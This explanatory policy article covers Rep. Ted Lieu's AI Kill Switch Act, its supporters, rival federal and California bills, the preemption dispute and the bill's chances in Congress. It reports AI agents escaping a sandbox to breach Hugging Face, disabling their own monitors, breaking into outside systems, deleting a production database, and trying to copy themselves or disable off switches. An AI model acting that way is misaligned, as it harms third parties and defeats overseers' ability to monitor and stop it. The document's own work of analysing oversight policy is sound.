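The announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office lists five supporters: the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and "AI and National Security Lead". The last is a job title, apparently that of Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, whose statement is in the same announcement. The BBC repeated the title as the name of a group.

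Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill because, he said, no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called the bill a commonsense safeguard. In the sponsors' announcement, he praised it for letting the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". ARI's own press release, MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, quotes him as saying "serious risks" instead. Neither version matches the bill, which would let DHS act only after an incident had happened. MacKenzie's summary lower on the same page correctly describes this limit.

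Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers and enter "higher-stakes markets" that their competitors can't. He offered no evidence, but a bank might well prefer an agent that it knows somebody can stop. If so, developers already have a reason to build good controls, and the law would matter mostly for companies that would otherwise neglect them.

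ControlAI supports the bill only as a first step. Connor Leahy, its US executive director, called it "a great step in the right direction" but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The bill does not limit what companies may build, and it allows an order only after an incident, which might be too late if ControlAI is right about superintelligence. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raised a related doubt, noting that AI models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable off switches.

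Other critics worried more about the government abusing the power. The bill's name was also awkward for the administration. Politico noted that the day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

### What the AI companies said

OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when the BBC asked them about the bill on 23 July, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a BBC report reprinted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the industry's main trade groups do not appear to have endorsed or opposed the bill by the end of October. Politico, Roll Call and the BBC did not quote Google or the trade groups when the bill came out.

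OpenAI commented publicly on AI legislation in general. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to fund testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement that the government approve models before release (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, 2026). On 29 July, six days after Lieu introduced his bill, Altman met lawmakers in Washington and told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation (PYMNTS, *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, 2026).

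Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote on 9 September that Congress should act before it adjourned and should prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". On 15 September he backed the part of a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported such a federal mandate.

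OpenAI was also building some of what Lieu's bill would require. On 2 September it told House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that its engineers were working on automated shutdown. It did not send them the logs of the Hugging Face breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The bill would let DHS subpoena such records, which is a bigger change for OpenAI than having to keep an off switch. That could be one reason it did not send the logs, but the company has not said why.

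Anthropic's public comments were closer to the bill's theme. In June, co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Lieu used almost the same image in August. But Clark was talking about the ability to control AI development, which Lieu's bill would not regulate.

In early August, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other firms went further than their companies by asking the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reprinted, used their statement to argue for action in Congress. The statement supports slower development, which the bill would not require, so it is not an endorsement of the bill.

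### Lieu's case on CNBC

On 6 August Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass the bill "this year" because advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, were already hacking other companies. He was referring to hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. All of them happened during cybersecurity tests, which the bill largely excludes. The October cases in which OpenAI's agents disabled their monitors during ordinary work later supported his argument better.

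Lieu also said the bill would not slow companies down in building their models, and compared it to crash testing for cars. He was mostly right about the pace of development, since the bill requires no approval before release and the largest developers can already stop the models they host. The comparison fits less well, because manufacturers crash-test a car before they sell it, and the bill requires no safety test at any stage. A week later Lieu compared the bill to a recall, which is much closer.

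Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written would not affect models that anyone can download, because people can change such a model however they like once its developer has released it. He called this "a difficult problem" and left open adding these models to the bill's "alert system" later, according to his office. At the time, officials and AI companies were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which were quickly catching up with the leading American ones. Lieu could cite their progress as a reason to pass the bill quickly, though it is also a reason to broaden the bill to cover such models.

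### Lieu's August article

In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026), published on 14 August, Lieu drew three lessons from the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that advanced models "will stop at nothing to complete a task", that a sandbox had failed to contain the model, and that the model had acted without malice, so one given bad intentions could be worse.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI's agents were relentless, but not enough to say they would "stop at nothing". Many kept attacking after they had the answer they needed. But only a small share of the agents OpenAI launched joined the attack, though many of the others may never have seen the message board where the agents organized it.

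The OpenAI case supports Lieu's point about sandboxes, since the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. The Anthropic cases, which he also described as models "going rogue", are weaker evidence. Anthropic found three incidents since April in which its Claude models broke into outside companies' systems without permission, but an outside vendor had mistakenly given the models internet access, so they did not have to break out of a sandbox first.

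His question about bad intent is fair. A criminal using a hosted model could lose access under the bill, but could avoid that by downloading a model instead.

Lieu then turned to agents that make mistakes no person would. If he sent his son to buy milk with $4 and the price had risen to $5, he wrote, his son would come home without milk rather than rob a bank for the extra dollar. His real-world example was the agent that deleted a company's production database in April. Lieu quoted the agent's explanation that it had acted on its own and should have asked first. This explanation is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the data, because a model can give a plausible reason that isn't the true cause. An off switch would have helped only if somebody had used it before the agent deleted the data.

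Lieu has used a different safeguard himself. About a year earlier, he had used an agent to pitch an opinion article to the Los Angeles Times. He set up a new email account for it because he could not predict what it would do with what it found in his real one. This sensible precaution limited what the agent could reach, and the bill has no similar requirement.

He also argued that kill switches are ordinary. Factories, subways, power grids and jet skis have them, and the owner of a stolen iPhone can erase it remotely. These examples are good arguments for requiring companies to keep an off switch, but they offer little support for letting the government order its use, since the rider of a jet ski, not the government, decides when to stop it. Lieu relied on product recalls to justify the government's power to order a shutdown. The iPhone is also an odd example because nobody can remotely erase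 a model that someone has downloaded.

The article ended by claiming that too many AI systems have "a gas pedal and no brake". Both companies at the center of his argument had switched off their models that summer. OpenAI was slow to realize it needed to, which is a real problem, but a different one from being unable to switch a model off.

### The 86% poll

Lieu also cited a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. In a divided Washington, he wrote, "that is about as close to consensus as it gets". The sponsors' announcement attributes the figure to the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that commissions polls on AI, and says majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreed. Neither document gives the poll's question wording, sample size or dates, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is.

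Even taken at face value, the poll covers only half of the bill. The announcement describes support for a "guaranteed shutdown capability", which is the duty on companies. Leahy said Americans "overwhelmingly support" giving the government the power to shut systems down, but the poll as described does not show that. Someone could want OpenAI to have an off switch without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when OpenAI uses it. A Republican senator proposed almost exactly that arrangement in September.

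### The bill in committee and a different one in the Senate

The U.S. House of Representatives record shows that H.R. 9917 was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Homeland Security Committee the same day. The bill went to the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee the next day. By the end of October the committee had not voted on it, and there was no sign of a hearing or a markup. Moran was the only cosponsor that Lieu announced, and in mid-September Roll Call still described it as Lieu's bill with Moran.

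The AI Kill Switch Act had no known Senate companion, a bill with the same text that senators could have moved at the same time. The closest equivalent was the AI Emergency Button Act by John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, named in The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy wanted companies to have a kill switch that they controlled themselves, with no government role in operating it.

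On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and blocked it. Paul said the next day that it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor without hearing from the people who work in it, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). His complaint was largely about procedure, and a committee hearing would have answered some of it. But Kennedy also said there was "no appetite" among Senate Republicans for doing anything about AI. If he was right, Lieu's bill would have been harder to pass than Kennedy's, because it asks Republicans to accept a new federal power as well as a duty on companies.

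### Why Congress passed nothing before the election

Congress returned in September amid much alarm about AI. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned and warned that the people developing AI sincerely thought it "could kill us all" before 2030. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that lawmakers in both parties said they were worried but had no plan that enough of them supported.

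Many Republican leaders doubted that a law was needed. Speaker Mike Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies "can self-police". President Trump opposed new restrictions. Even Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator who rejected Trump's description of the issue as a "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules first. Congress could then write some of them into law.

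Supporters of a law disagreed about what it should include. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. The FRONTIER Act had also lost support among Democrats and safety advocates over a provision to override state laws. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, said he was working toward a possible markup but did not know whether he could get a bipartisan agreement.

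Senate negotiators were counting on a different bill from Lieu's. Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* cites sources who called a draft by Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, the only viable option before 2027. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* repeated the claim but called the draft the only realistic chance before the midterms. The difference matters for Lieu because the lame duck session falls after the midterms but before 2027.

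House Democratic leaders were not putting Lieu's bill first either. On 14 September, Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Lori Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act as an example of what the party was doing on AI. Lieu urged support for his own bill the next day. Jeffries would have known about the bill, since Lieu was vice chair of the caucus and a co-chair of Jeffries's AI commission.

Time was also very short. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see a solution that would get a vote in that work period, when the Senate had other priorities. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that Tuesday, despite the week's headlines. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the next morning the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut". Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing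 an AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably in the lame duck session too.

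## Other federal bills and the dispute over state AI laws

On 23 July 2026, the day Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a longer and more ambitious bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). By early December, there were three more proposals: a bill to ban superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent; the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House draft; and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

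Lieu's bill would let the government stop an AI system only after an incident. The other bills would let it step in earlier, though they differ on how much earlier.

| Proposal | Who decides | What permits action | Before or after release | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | DHS | A covered incident that has already happened | Mostly after | Stay in force |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | An imminent catastrophic risk | Either | July text bars new state rules on the same subjects; November revision keeps stronger ones |
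| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Commerce Department | A serious and immediate danger | Probably either | Stronger ones stay in force |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | No incident needed, because advanced models need approval | Before | Stronger ones stay in force |
| Sanders bill | A new Department of AI | The system would be superintelligent | Before | Unclear |

### How early the government could step in

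Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", without asking a judge first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) text defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

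- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could act before anyone is hurt, including on a model that a company is still developing or uses only internally. Lieu's bill has a much lower threshold for harm but requires something to have gone wrong already. If an agent removed its own monitor during routine work, as one of OpenAI's did in October, DHS could probably issue an order under Lieu's bill, but Commerce probably could not under the FRONTIER Act, because a coding agent without a monitor is not close to killing 50 people.

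It is harder to say whether the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would have covered the July breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have escaped that power by arguing that its research model was unreleased or that the attack began in a test. But Commerce would have had to find a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and what the agents took from Hugging Face fell well short of that. Commerce could plausibly have argued that agents capable of such a breach might soon attack something more important, but that argument depends on a forecast, which Lieu's bill does not require.

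The FRONTIER Act gives companies more protection than Lieu's bill does once an order arrives. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days, and the company would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The company could ask for a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court. Lieu's bill has no such time limits, and its maximum fine for defying an order is twice the FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day. But the FRONTIER Act would also make willful violations a crime.

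The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably rule out another export control letter like the one Anthropic received in June, at least if the government gave catastrophic risk as its reason. The act could also conflict with Lieu's bill if Congress passed both as written. If DHS ordered a shutdown under Lieu's bill after an agent attacked a power grid, the company could argue that only Commerce had the authority to order one. Congress could resolve this conflict by adding a sentence to either bill.

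Trahan published a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that the revision would still let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, released their outline the same day. In a release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy said companies should show they had done their homework before powerful systems went into wide use. According to Transformer, the draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against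 third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, while the emergency power in Lieu's bill would apparently apply immediately.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further before release by requiring government approval for advanced models. A press release carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December called it commonsense oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. In September, Schiff (2026) had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that the law should require independent monitors inside every company. Monitors might have been more useful than release approvals in July, because OpenAI's research model was unreleased and the approval rule would not have applied to it.

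On 23 September, Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of AI to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It comes closer than Lieu's bill to what ControlAI and others worried about human extinction are asking for. But to enforce the ban, a regulator would have to decide that a system was going to be superintelligent before anyone had finished building it, and there is no agreed test for that.

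Anthropic also circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Hashim's reading suggests the company may have wanted a narrower power to block unsafe models than its June statement implied.

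### Pass the narrow bill first?

Lieu's bill is short and went to one House committee. The FRONTIER Act went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, was a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. Besides frontier safety, the draft covered the workforce, education, research, international cooperation and sharing information about cyber threats.

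The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the June draft the best chance yet for significant federal action but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. The AFL-CIO, the main US labor federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the draft's limits on state laws. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise preferred to wait for legislation from Brett Guthrie, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

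Lieu helped defeat the draft. He co-leads a House Democratic commission on AI, which said on the day the draft was released that it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not be a basis for productive talks. Lieu later said that the commission spoke only for itself. He agreed with Trahan that regulating AI was urgent, but said members first had to build a consensus.

Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced only the draft's frontier safety provisions, as the FRONTIER Act, with narrower limits on state laws. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. The cuts won over at least one opponent, and Lieu's bill contains even less disputed material.

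However, a narrow bill also gives Lieu less to bargain with. Scalise and many AI companies want federal law to override state rules, which Lieu's bill would not do. A Republican who dislikes AI regulation might accept a federal safety law in exchange for relief from state ones, but would have little reason to accept a new DHS power by itself. Kennedy's Senate bill was even narrower and still failed in September.

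The other objection is that an off switch without testing or audits would be used too late. Under Lieu's bill, DHS would usually depend on the company to notice and report an incident. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce license outside evaluators, called independent verification organizations. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one and let it see unredacted records at any time. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours.

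In OpenAI's case, an outside evaluator with full access might have asked in May why agents were leaving each other messages. But OpenAI's own staff missed the significance of the messages, so an evaluator might have too, especially one that had to report only every six months. Outside review would still probably have been better than none, and evaluators who work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would have a better chance of noticing.

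Lieu's bill could still be useful. If an agent is attacking a hospital and its developer refuses to stop it, an audit from the previous year will not help. Lieu plans to propose the other approach separately, but Congress might pass his easier bill first, feel that it has dealt with AI, and never take up the harder one. Hashim worried that Anthropic's draft would forestall stronger rules in this way. The risk is smaller with Lieu's bill because it leaves states free to act in the meantime.

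### Floor or ceiling

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws, or a ceiling, which also overrides stricter ones.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The June draft would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them. A document from Trahan's office said that the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing laws and preempting them. The draft would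 also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, which has little to do with catastrophes.

Brad Carson, whose group ARI also supports Lieu's bill, said the draft turned a floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

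The July version of the FRONTIER Act was narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. But the three restricted areas cover most of what the California, New York, and Illinois laws do, and Rep. Lori Trahan's office named those laws as the clause's targets.

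Trahan's November outline dropped that. It would keep state laws that protect people more and override weaker ones "to create a federal floor", according to Broadband Breakfast, which noted at the end of the month that no bill text had followed. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors took the same position that day, and Maloy, a Republican, said that Utah and other states should have room for their own safeguards. The leading bipartisan proposal in June would have set a federal ceiling, but by early December all three main frameworks would set a floor.

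Lieu's bill doesn't override state AI safety laws, so a company could have to report the same event to DHS within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours. A state could also set stricter requirements for the off switch than DHS does. Federal law would still prevail in a direct conflict under the Constitution, so no state could order a company to keep running a system that DHS had lawfully shut down.

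### Lieu's own position

Lieu has never opposed preemption outright. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025), he said he could accept it if Congress first set a "reasonable standard", but that state rules "can't simply be replaced with nothing". More than 17 states were working on AI laws at the time. He called the resulting patchwork inefficient and "not ideal", but thought the states were justified in acting while Congress did not.

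Lieu was objecting to the Trump administration's attempts to freeze state AI laws for ten years. The Senate had rejected the first attempt by 99 votes to 1, and Lieu said the second, which would have attached the freeze to the annual defense bill, would also fail. When President Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, Lieu's office replied that only Congress could create a national framework that overrides those laws.

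On 9 November 2026, Lieu asked the industry whether it wanted the federal government to regulate AI or "50 states to do it". In the same interview he said he would reject any bill that treated federal standards as a ceiling. These positions are in tension, because companies want a federal law mainly so that they can follow one set of rules, and any state could add to a federal minimum. Lieu is offering a decent minimum everywhere, which would reduce the pressure on states to pass their own laws without taking away their right to.

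On 1 December he compared this to HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law. HIPAA's privacy rules override conflicting state laws, except where the state law protects patients better. California's medical privacy law, for example, is stricter in some respects, and hospitals there have to follow both it and HIPAA. This arrangement has lasted for more than two decades, so a large industry can evidently operate under a federal floor.

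But the comparison also suggests that federal AI rules could be slow to take effect. Congress left the details of health privacy to a federal department, much as Lieu wants to leave the details of AI rules to agencies. The department issued its privacy rule in December 2000, and most health providers did not have to comply until April 2003, more than six years after the law passed. Judging which of two rules is stricter may also be harder for AI than for health privacy. For example, a state might require more audits than the federal government but accept less detail in each one.

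Lieu has not yet published the bill that would contain this floor. He has described it as "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill" and told the industry, "You're gonna get regulated." Saxena reported that he plans to release it before the end of the year. In December 2025 he was already combining bipartisan proposals into one large bill, and he named disclosure as one of the clearest areas of agreement. His commission also promised to give Hakeem Jeffries a framework for AI policy by the end of 2026. A bill introduced in the last weeks of a Congress has almost no chance of passing in it, so this one is effectively a plan for January, when Democrats take over the House.

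### California's shutdown proposals

In 2024, two years before Lieu's bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to build the ability to shut it down fully. It would have applied to models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, at cloud prices, a threshold very similar to Lieu's. SB 1047 was clearer about which prices to use, specifying those at the start of training.

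SB 1047 covered only model copies that the developer controlled. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly, although the attorney general could have asked a court for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to Lieu's bill as written, though DHS could change the bill's thresholds.

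A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require an off switch. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) argued that how California carried out SB 53 would affect AI policy in the rest of the country and abroad.

The state returned to the idea of shutdowns on 18 November 2026, when Newsom's office published recommendations for mandatory safety standards and stronger oversight. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* grouped these recommendations with that week's federal proposals as plans that would allow emergency shutdowns. It warned that such a power is of little use unless officials know what evidence permits its use, who can use it and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

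On 7 December, California state senators introduced a package of bills that would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, set safety standards and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models, PYMNTS reported the next day in *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the bills.

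Congress's decision on preemption could determine how much of the package survives. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would probably block the auditors, but it might not block the shutdown plans, which don't clearly fall into any of those areas. Trahan's November revision would allow both if they protected people more than the federal rules did, and Lieu's bill would not preempt either.

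## November and December 2026: the attempt to pass the bill before January

Democrats won control of the House and the Senate in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. About a week later, Reuters reported that they were preparing AI bills for January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The proposals would require independent testing of advanced systems, strengthen consumer protection and perhaps clarify when a company is liable for harm. The proposals EconoTimes listed did not include a power to shut systems down.

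Lieu had been asking Congress since August to pass his bill "this year", and he repeated the request to Bloomberg Government on 9 November. He was then the "presumptive next chair" of the House Democratic Caucus, according to an article excerpt on his office's website. House Democrats elected him chair on 18 November.

On 1 December Drew Clark, the publisher of Broadband Breakfast, interviewed Lieu at the National Press Club in Washington. Lieu was still pushing the kill switch bill, but the event and many of his plans were about AI in the next Congress. Saxena reported that he told the industry and the Trump administration, "Your choice is not between regulation or no regulation."

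A week later, on 8 December, House Republicans had the text of the annual defense policy bill ready, 26 days before the new Congress convenes on 3 January.

The practical deadline is earlier if President Trump does not want to sign the kill switch bill, because he could use a pocket veto. If the bill reached him on Tuesday 22 December, his ten days to act on it would end on Saturday 2 January. If it reached him any later, he might be able to block it by leaving it unsigned. Lieu therefore had about two weeks from 8 December to get the bill through both chambers. Even then, a veto on the last day would leave Congress almost no time to override it.

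### What the caucus chair can and cannot do

As caucus chair, Lieu will be able to put a bill on the agenda of the party's meetings and promote it publicly as a party leader, but he can't schedule a hearing, call a House floor vote or compel a committee chair to act. The Speaker, the majority leader and the committee chairs hold those powers, and they are all Republicans until Lieu becomes chair on 3 January.

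The election makes it easier for Lieu to ask for help. Republicans usually need some Democratic votes in the Senate to pass a defense or spending bill, so Democrats can ask for something in return. Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, who lead the party in the House and Senate, do most of that bargaining. Lieu is well placed to ask Jeffries to include the kill switch bill, but many other members have requests too, including Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act Jeffries praised in September.

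In January, Lieu will join the group that sets the agenda for a Democratic House, according to Broadband Breakfast. He will then serve in the leadership with the people who schedule votes.

The majority also has more power to get information from companies. In late September, three House Democrats who lead the party's AI work demanded that five technology chief executives provide information about cyberattacks by rogue agents, according to an article excerpt from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The minority normally cannot force a company to answer such a letter, but a committee controlled by Democrats could subpoena the information.

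### Through the committee, or around it

The bill would ordinarily go through the House Homeland Security Committee first. Its chair, the New York Republican Andrew Garbarino, would have to schedule a markup, where a majority of the members voting could approve the bill. Republican leaders would then have to bring it to the floor, where it would need a simple majority, or 218 votes if all 435 members voted.

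At the end of November, four months after Lieu introduced it, the bill was still in committee. A willing committee could finish its work on the bill in about a week, since it needs only a few days' notice to hold a markup. Skipping the markup would mean losing the best opportunity to fix the bill's exclusion for testing.

Republican leaders could skip the committee and bring the bill up under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority, or 290 votes if every member voted. As the minority, Democrats have at most 217 votes, so Lieu would need at least 73 Republicans. The sponsors would also have to agree on any changes to the text before it reached the floor.

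Lieu was far short of 73 public Republican supporters. The bill's House record listed twelve cosponsors by 23 October, only two of them Republicans. Nathaniel Moran was the only cosponsor until 15 September, when Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, signed on. Nine more Democrats joined between 1 and 19 October.

Members often vote for bills they have not cosponsored, so the cosponsor list understates the support Lieu could expect in a vote. It is more useful as a sign of momentum. The list grew quickly in early October, but almost all the new cosponsors were Democrats, and the votes Lieu still needed were Republican.

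The Republican House does pass bipartisan bills that Lieu supports. On 15 September it passed Tyler's Law, which aims to prevent fentanyl overdoses, Lieu's office announced that day. But preventing overdoses wins wide agreement more easily than letting the government shut down a product that millions of people use.

### A discharge petition

Members can use a discharge petition to force a bill out of committee against the leadership's wishes. The petition needs 218 signatures, even when seats are vacant. The bill must first have been in committee for 30 legislative days, meaning days on which the House convenes. H.R. 9917 has probably met that condition, because even very short sessions count.

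Once the 218th member signs, seven legislative days must pass before any signer can announce a plan to call up the petition. The Speaker then has two legislative days to schedule a vote. If 218 members had signed by 8 December and the House had then met every weekday, the vote would have come around 21 December. The House rarely meets that often just before Christmas. The bill would then have needed to pass the Senate.

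Collecting the signatures usually takes much longer than the wait. Supporters of releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein began their petition in early September 2025 and did not get the 218th signature until mid-November, even though the subject dominated the news. Lieu and his twelve cosponsors were likely to sign, but even if every Democrat joined them, he would need some Republicans. Signing a petition also defies a member's own leaders more openly than cosponsoring a bill does, because it takes control of the floor away from them.

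Luna has been willing to do that. In March 2025, Luna's petition to let new parents in Congress vote by proxy reached 218 signatures. Speaker Mike Johnson tried to stop it with a procedural vote and lost, but Luna later settled for a weaker arrangement. If anyone in the party wanted to try the same thing with the kill switch bill, Luna would be a natural partner. By early December there was no public sign that Lieu had started a petition, and it was too late for one to be of much use in this Congress.

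### The defense bill and spending bills

Sponsors who want to attach a proposal to a larger bill in December usually favor the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. The combined bill needs a simple majority in the House, or two-thirds if leaders use a faster procedure, and normally 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. The proposal doesn't need a separate vote, but the leaders and committee chairs who negotiate the final text have to accept it.

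Others have tried to add AI provisions to the defense bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had tried to add an exemption to this year's bill that would let competing companies cooperate in ways competition law might otherwise forbid. The year before, the Trump administration tried and failed to add a freeze on state AI laws. The president's support was therefore not enough to get a disputed AI provision into the defense bill, and Lieu's bill does not appear to have his support.

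The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows how much unrelated legislation a defense bill can include. Four of its nine divisions deal with the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. None is devoted to AI or homeland security, though the last, "Other Matters", could cover almost any subject.

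One section of the bill would create a pilot program on automated tools for managing data security in AI systems. These tools identify where an organization keeps sensitive data and who can access it. They would help protect information that AI systems use, but would not give anyone the power to shut down a company's model.

The 8 December text also includes a section on a "joint explanatory statement", a document that usually accompanies a compromise between House and Senate negotiators. Leaders seldom allow amendments at that stage because a single change can reopen the whole deal, so anything not already in the text had very little chance of being added.

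A spending bill could also carry the proposal, with the same votes. House and Senate rules discourage members from putting new policy into spending bills, but leaders can get around those rules when they agree. There was no public sign that they planned to do so for H.R. 9917.

The Take It Down Act shows how easily this route can fail. The act bans publishing intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Negotiators included it in a year-end spending deal in December 2024, but the deal collapsed within days and its replacement left the act out. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and Trump signed it in May.

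### Rand Paul and the Senate

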